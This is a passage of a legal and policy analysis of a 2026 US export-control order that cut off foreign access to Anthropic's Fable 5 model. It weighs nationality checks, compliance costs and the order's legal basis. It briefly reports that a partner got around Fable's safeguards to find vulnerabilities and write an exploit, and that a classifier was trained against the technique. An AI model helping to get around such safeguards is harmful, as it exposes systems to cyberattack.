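Lutnick's letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, who gave the fullest public account. By his account, a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had shown that it could get around Fable's safeguards. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable. The official who spoke to Axios said the model had to stay locked down until the government's national security systems were better protected, which might take a few weeks.

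Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws, and had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. At the end of June, it disclosed that Fable had also written code to exploit a flaw in one case. But it reported that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit, and that Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, could find the same vulnerabilities.

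Anthropic ran those tests itself and plainly wanted that result. But if the tests are accurate, keeping Fable 5 from foreigners did almost nothing to reduce the risk from this particular technique, because a Chinese model could already do the same work.

The government's better argument is about what might have happened next, and it is a respectable reason for a short suspension. Fable was one of the most capable hacking models in existence, and within days of its release somebody had found a gap in the safeguards that kept the public from using those capabilities. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, gives the export lawyer's version of the argument, that the government should stop the export first and settle the technical merits later.

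A jailbreak is a poor reason to restrict access by nationality. The order left an American criminal free to use the jailbreak but barred the UK's AI Security Institute, which was testing the models at the time. A new classifier finally addressed the problem Amazon reported by checking each request, regardless of who sent it.

Some people suspected that the government's order to Anthropic was motivated by a grudge. The Pentagon had already declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on comparable models. On June 26, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to approved partners at the government's request, which suggests that officials were worried about more than one company, though Anthropic received an order rather than a request.

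### The argument from unverifiable nationality

Anthropic's reasoning on the evening of June 12 can be set out like this:

1. The order covers every foreign person, anywhere in the world.
2. It takes effect at once.
3. Anthropic has no reliable way to check nationality in real time.
4. Serving a foreign person without a licence carries penalties.
5. So Anthropic can serve nobody.

The first premise is true and, if anything, understated. Anthropic's public statement mentioned only foreign nationals, but the letter also covered exports "to any destination worldwide". If a chatbot's reply counts as an export, a reply to an American teacher in Ottawa is an export to Canada, just as a reply to her Canadian neighbour is. On that reading, Anthropic could safely serve only people in the United States who were not foreign persons.

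The order also drew far fewer distinctions than ordinary export rules. Releasing technology to a foreign person counts as an export to that person's own country, whether the release happens in the United States (a deemed export) or in a third country (a deemed re-export). Whether a company needs a licence therefore normally depends on the person's country, and much technology that would need a licence for a Russian engineer needs none for a Canadian. The June letter treated the two alike, so Anthropic at least did not have to decide whether an Indian citizen with British residence counted as Indian or British.

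The Export Control Reform Act allows civil fines of more than $300,000 per violation, and up to 20 years in prison for individuals who violate it wilfully. An honest mistake about one user would lead to a fine at worst. But a company that had read the letter, knew it had foreign users and kept the models available would have struggled to deny that it acted wilfully, even if it could not identify any of those users.

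The last step of the argument is weak, because the premises strictly imply only that Anthropic could not serve anyone whose status it did not already know. The conclusion that it could serve nobody also requires that there was no sizeable group of users it already knew to be entitled to use the model. Its own American employees were such a group, since an employer knows its staff's immigration status, but they are not customers.

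### What might have stayed open

Four partial measures were at least conceivable.

| Measure | Foreign persons still served | On the evening of June 12 | With 90 days' notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve only American network addresses | Those in the United States, and VPN users abroad | Quick, but breaches the order | No better |
| Ask users to declare their status | Those who lie or misunderstand | Quick, but proves nothing | A clearer question, still no proof |
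| Serve users who have already shown a US passport | Few, mostly on shared accounts | Probably very few users | Could become a check open to everyone |
| Serve a list of verified American organisations | Their foreign staff and contractors | Anthropic did not know who these were | Organisations could certify their staff |

Suppose ten million people use Fable 5 from American addresses and 5% of them are foreign persons. Even with a perfect geoblock, Anthropic would still serve 500,000 people whom the order restricted. If it also asked everyone about their status, and 60% of the foreign persons answered honestly, 200,000 would remain. At $300,000 per person, the maximum fine is $60 billion. Although no regulator would collect that much, no lawyer would advise a client to incur that liability.

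Under a duty to take reasonable steps, these two measures together would have been a decent response for the first night. American websites used much the same approach for encryption software in the 1990s.

Anthropic's existing identity checks were little more help, since they covered only some users and accepted driving licences, which usually don't show nationality. Staff could have searched the stored images for American passports, but that would have taken more than 90 minutes and used the documents for a purpose that users had not been told about.

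A list of verified American customers would not have screened out everyone the order restricted, though it seems the most promising option because Anthropic knew which large companies it sold to. Legion would have belonged on any such list. It was formed under American law, so it was not itself a foreign person, but the order still restricted its Canadian developers.

The government itself used a list of American organisations as its solution on June 26. This worked because the second letter also exempted their foreign employees, so nobody had to check anyone's nationality. Anthropic could not have granted that exemption itself. It could have asked for one on the first night, and perhaps did, since Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* describes intense daily talks from the time the block began.

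The first letter had also left open the possibility of applying for an "individually validated" licence, which the government grants to a particular applicant for particular transactions. That procedure suits a company shipping machine tools to a factory in Turkey, but not a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users.

Anthropic was right, or very nearly right, that it had to withdraw the models from everyone on the first night. A few organisations that already restrict sensitive work to US persons, such as defence contractors, could perhaps have regained access within days with a signed certificate. Keeping the models on for anyone else would have meant knowingly breaching the order.

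### If Anthropic had had 90 days

With three months' warning, the second premise would no longer have held and the third would have mattered much less. A provider doesn't need to check nationality in real time if it can check beforehand and store the result.

Anthropic could have adapted its identity check for individuals to accept only documents showing that the export rules don't restrict the holder, such as a US passport or a green card, along with a live selfie. It would have needed a separate route for refugees and people with asylum, whom the rules don't restrict either. It would then have served those who passed, but only while they were in the United States.

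When the customer is an organisation, the employer is much better placed than the provider to check users' nationality. American employers already record each new hire's citizenship or immigration status on a federal form, and when they sponsor certain work visas they must state whether the job will involve a deemed export that needs a licence. The law restricts other uses of the hiring form, so most companies would have had to ask their staff again. They would also have had to trace which internal tools called Fable 5 and on whose behalf, including automated jobs that run overnight. After the order, Greenberg Traurig advised companies to consider whether they needed internal controls on the nationality of AI users.

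In the earlier example of ten million users, 9.5 million are entitled to access. If 40% of those have a suitable document and are willing to show it, 3.8 million people keep Fable 5 and 5.7 million lose it. That is a lot of over-blocking, but much less than blocking all 9.5 million. If one in 10,000 of the people using the verified accounts is a foreign person, perhaps on a borrowed login, Anthropic would be serving 380 restricted users instead of 200,000. Civil liability would still be strict, but a prosecutor would struggle to show that those 380 cases were wilful.

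Millions of people would have had to prove their immigration status to a chatbot company, and most of the model's foreign users would have been no better off. That would plainly not have been worth it for a ban that lasted less than three weeks, but if the ban had been expected to last a year, shutting out every American would have been harder to defend.

### The woman with a green card

The French citizen who lives in Brooklyn as a permanent resident is a good test case for any such system, because reasonable people could read about the order and disagree about whether it covered her.

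Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, written before the letter became public, described an order to suspend access "by any non-U.S. national". That wording would have barred her, because she is a French and not a U.S. national. The letter actually used the term "foreign person", and the export rules' definition of that term left her free to use Fable 5 in Brooklyn. Rozenshtein correctly identified who would be covered before the letter was published, writing that a control on the model's weights would reach Anthropic employees who were neither citizens nor permanent residents.

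Her employer might easily have got this wrong. A manager who read that the government had barred foreign nationals, and who knew that she had a French passport, could have taken her off every tool that used the model. A declaration with the badly worded question "Are you a foreign national?" would also remove her access, because she would honestly answer yes. She would keep her access if the question were "Are you a US citizen, permanent resident, refugee or person with asylum?", since she could honestly answer yes to that too.

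Both her French passport and her green card could also have been misleading. If the green card had expired the month before, she would still have been a permanent resident, because the status doesn't expire with the card. But a system that accepts only unexpired documents would have rejected her.

Then she flies to Japan for two weeks. She is still not a foreign person, but the letter also required a licence for exports to any destination worldwide, including Japan. Anthropic's summary of the order would have let her use Fable 5 there, but the letter's wording arguably would not. A careful provider would therefore have had to check her location each time she used the model, in addition to checking her status once.

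### Whether a chatbot's reply is an export

All of this assumes that the Commerce Department had the power to give the order, which lawyers doubt.

The department used an "is informed" letter, with which its export bureau, BIS, can privately tell a company that a particular kind of transaction now needs a licence, without a public rule or a comment period. Just Security says that the department has used such letters fairly regularly for sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, usually naming specific customers. This letter was unusual because it covered everyone in the world except Americans and lawful residents.

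Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the letter's two legal grounds. One was 15 C.F.R. 744.22, which lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries of concern, such as China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown accepts that a model with these hacking abilities could pose such a risk. But the rule is an awkward basis for cutting off a legal-software developer in Canada, unless the department can show that anything the developer receives is likely to reach one of those services.

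The other ground was 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. This suits the letter's breadth better because it is not tied to a list of countries. But it covers only exports, re-exports and transfers of technology, so it applied only if Fable 5 was technology and letting someone use it counted as exporting it.

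Export law defines technology as information necessary for developing, producing or using some other item. Rozenshtein calls a model's weights the cleanest fit for that definition, but they stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer asks a question. A control on the weights would have covered the company's foreign researchers, including some of those it needed to repair the safeguards, but hardly any of its customers.

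Rozenshtein suggests that individual replies might count instead. If Fable writes a working exploit for a foreign user, that reply arguably contains information needed to use a cyber weapon, and it has certainly reached the user. This seems to be the government's strongest theory, but it supports a much narrower order, covering replies like that one rather than all use of the model. Harvard Law Review points out that the letter named the models and did not mention their outputs.

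The remaining claim is that access to the model is itself a "release" of it. When BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it said that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release. A Fable user sends text and gets text back, without seeing the weights or source code.

BIS had taken the same position on remote computing in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website in June. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that, under these opinions, renting out computing power is not subject to the export rules. A company also does not export software by running it on an American server for foreigners to use, as long as they cannot download it and receive no code, licence key or controlled technology. Companies across the cloud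 industry had relied on this position for years.

The department would probably respond by pointing to distillation. If a lab can collect enough of Fable's replies to train a model that does much of the same, then giving it access slowly gives away the technology. Anthropic would have struggled to dismiss this argument because it had spent months accusing Chinese labs of distillation.

Harvard Law Review replies with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, and computers run a translated version called object code. A skilled engineer can reconstruct something like the source code from the object code with a lot of effort, but the deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code. If the possibility of laborious copying does not make object code a release, it is hard to see why it should make a chatbot's replies a release.

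The comparison is good, though it covers only half of the order. Object code is exempt when a foreigner receives it inside the United States, but sending it abroad is still an export. So the argument helps the Canadian engineer in Seattle more than it helps Legion's developers in Canada, who have to rely on the advisory opinions.

The distillation theory also has a problem of scale. The copying that Anthropic described in February took millions of exchanges through thousands of false accounts. Concern about that would naturally lead to a limit on volume or a ban on serving particular labs. It is a much weaker explanation for a restriction that applies even to one person asking one question.

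### Congress and the November rule

A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, made the department's position more awkward. It would let BIS regulate remote access as well as exports, re-exports and transfers. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden had introduced a Senate version the month before. Sen. McCormick's office said in *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025) that existing law "does not explicitly address remote access". The bill was still pending in late June, when FDD Action urged Congress to pass it in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

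Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both take the bill as a sign that BIS lacked the power it claimed. That inference is reasonable but limited, because legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt rather than because they are sure there is a gap. American courts are also wary of inferring much from bills that have not become law. The bureau's own advisory opinions are better evidence, because they record how it understood its powers when it was not in a dispute with Anthropic.

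*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security issued without waiting for Congress, took effect on November 19. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide a lot of computing power to companies based in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The threshold for computing power is 12 million units of processing performance, equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

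| | June letter | November rule |
|---|---|---|
| What it controls | Two named models | Advanced chips in data centres that sell computing power |
| Attribute that matters | Each user's legal status, and location | Where a customer company, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters |
| Smallest use covered | A single request | About 760 H100 chips' worth |
| Knowledge | Not needed for a civil penalty | Needed; awareness of a high probability counts |
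| Time to comply | About 90 minutes, according to Legion | 90 days to get a licence for services already running |
| Public comment | None | 60 days, after the rule took effect |

Nearly every line of the November rule is easier to obey. A data centre that rents out hundreds of chips has contracts, invoices and a sales team that has met the customer. Compliance departments already trace corporate parents, though this is not always simple. The rule also avoids the argument about releases, because it requires a licence for supplying chips or changing their use, and chips can undoubtedly be exported.

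The November rule therefore doesn't resolve the question from June. Wiley thinks it narrows the old position on remote access without overturning it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that the rule formally deleted the export category for model weights, which the Biden administration had created and the Trump administration had never enforced. So the published rules now cover AI models less than they did before, and the November rule doesn't stop the department from sending another letter like the one in June.

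Mayer Brown suggests that, instead of sending a letter, BIS could temporarily classify models with certain measured abilities in a category it keeps for newly controlled items. This would be better because developers could see in advance which models the controls would cover.

### What the withdrawal cost

Withdrawing the model complied with the order almost perfectly, because it cut off every restricted user, including those who would have lied, borrowed an account or reached the model through someone else's software. No other response deals with intermediaries so easily, because an automated job that calls a model gets nothing if the model is off. Anthropic did not have to collect passports, so it created no new store of documents for criminals to steal. The shutdown also did not single out people who had once logged in from a sanctioned country, as Slack's account closures did in 2018.

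Withdrawing the models also blocked every entitled user. Under the earlier cost formula, withdrawal can still be the cheapest choice for a provider when the penalty is enormous and each lost customer costs it little. Anthropic's loss was significant, since these were its newest models and it was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it must have judged the legal risk to be very large.

People who defend computer systems probably lost the most. If the official who spoke to Axios was right that the government needed time to protect its own systems, switching off the strongest tool for finding flaws in them seems counterproductive. A security researcher quoted in R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* said that the people behind the original report had only been "asking questions normal defenders would ask AI", and called the order an own goal. The June 26 letter looks like an admission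 of the problem, because it restored Mythos 5 to organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure while ordinary customers still waited for Fable 5.

The shutdown provided some safety. For 18 days nobody could use this jailbreak on Fable 5 or look for a worse one, and Anthropic used the time to train a classifier against it. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* therefore goes too far when it argues that the shutdown provided no safety at all. But the classifier did not require a worldwide shutdown, and Anthropic maintains that the jailbreak had exposed nothing dangerous.

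Ordinary customers lost less than the headlines suggested, because Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models kept working. Legion told the court that the harm to it was "immediate, irreparable, and existential". But Fable 5 had been public for only three days when Anthropic withdrew it, so unless Legion had early access, it had run its business on something else until the model's release that Tuesday. Its competitors lost Fable 5 too. Legion would have had a much stronger complaint if the ban had lasted a year and Anthropic had reopened the model only to US persons, because rivals whose developers were all American would have regained access while its own team in Canada would not.

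That possibility suggests that total withdrawal has an uncomfortable advantage. When Americans lose a product because of a rule aimed at foreigners, they complain to a government that has to listen to them. Rozenshtein thought both sides wanted a quick settlement, the government because a long ban on a leading model could shake confidence in the American AI industry. If Anthropic had managed to cut off only the Canadian engineer and people like him, the order would have been just as legally doubtful but might well have lasted longer.

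Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blames the government's lack of milder options. He wants a standard process for judging a model's security risks, with remedies proportionate to those risks. The June order could have been milder even without such a process. Commerce could have exempted the foreign staff of American companies on the first day instead of the fifteenth, or given Anthropic a week to sort its customers. It could also have ordered Anthropic to block the kind of request in Amazon's report, which Anthropic could have done without checking passports.
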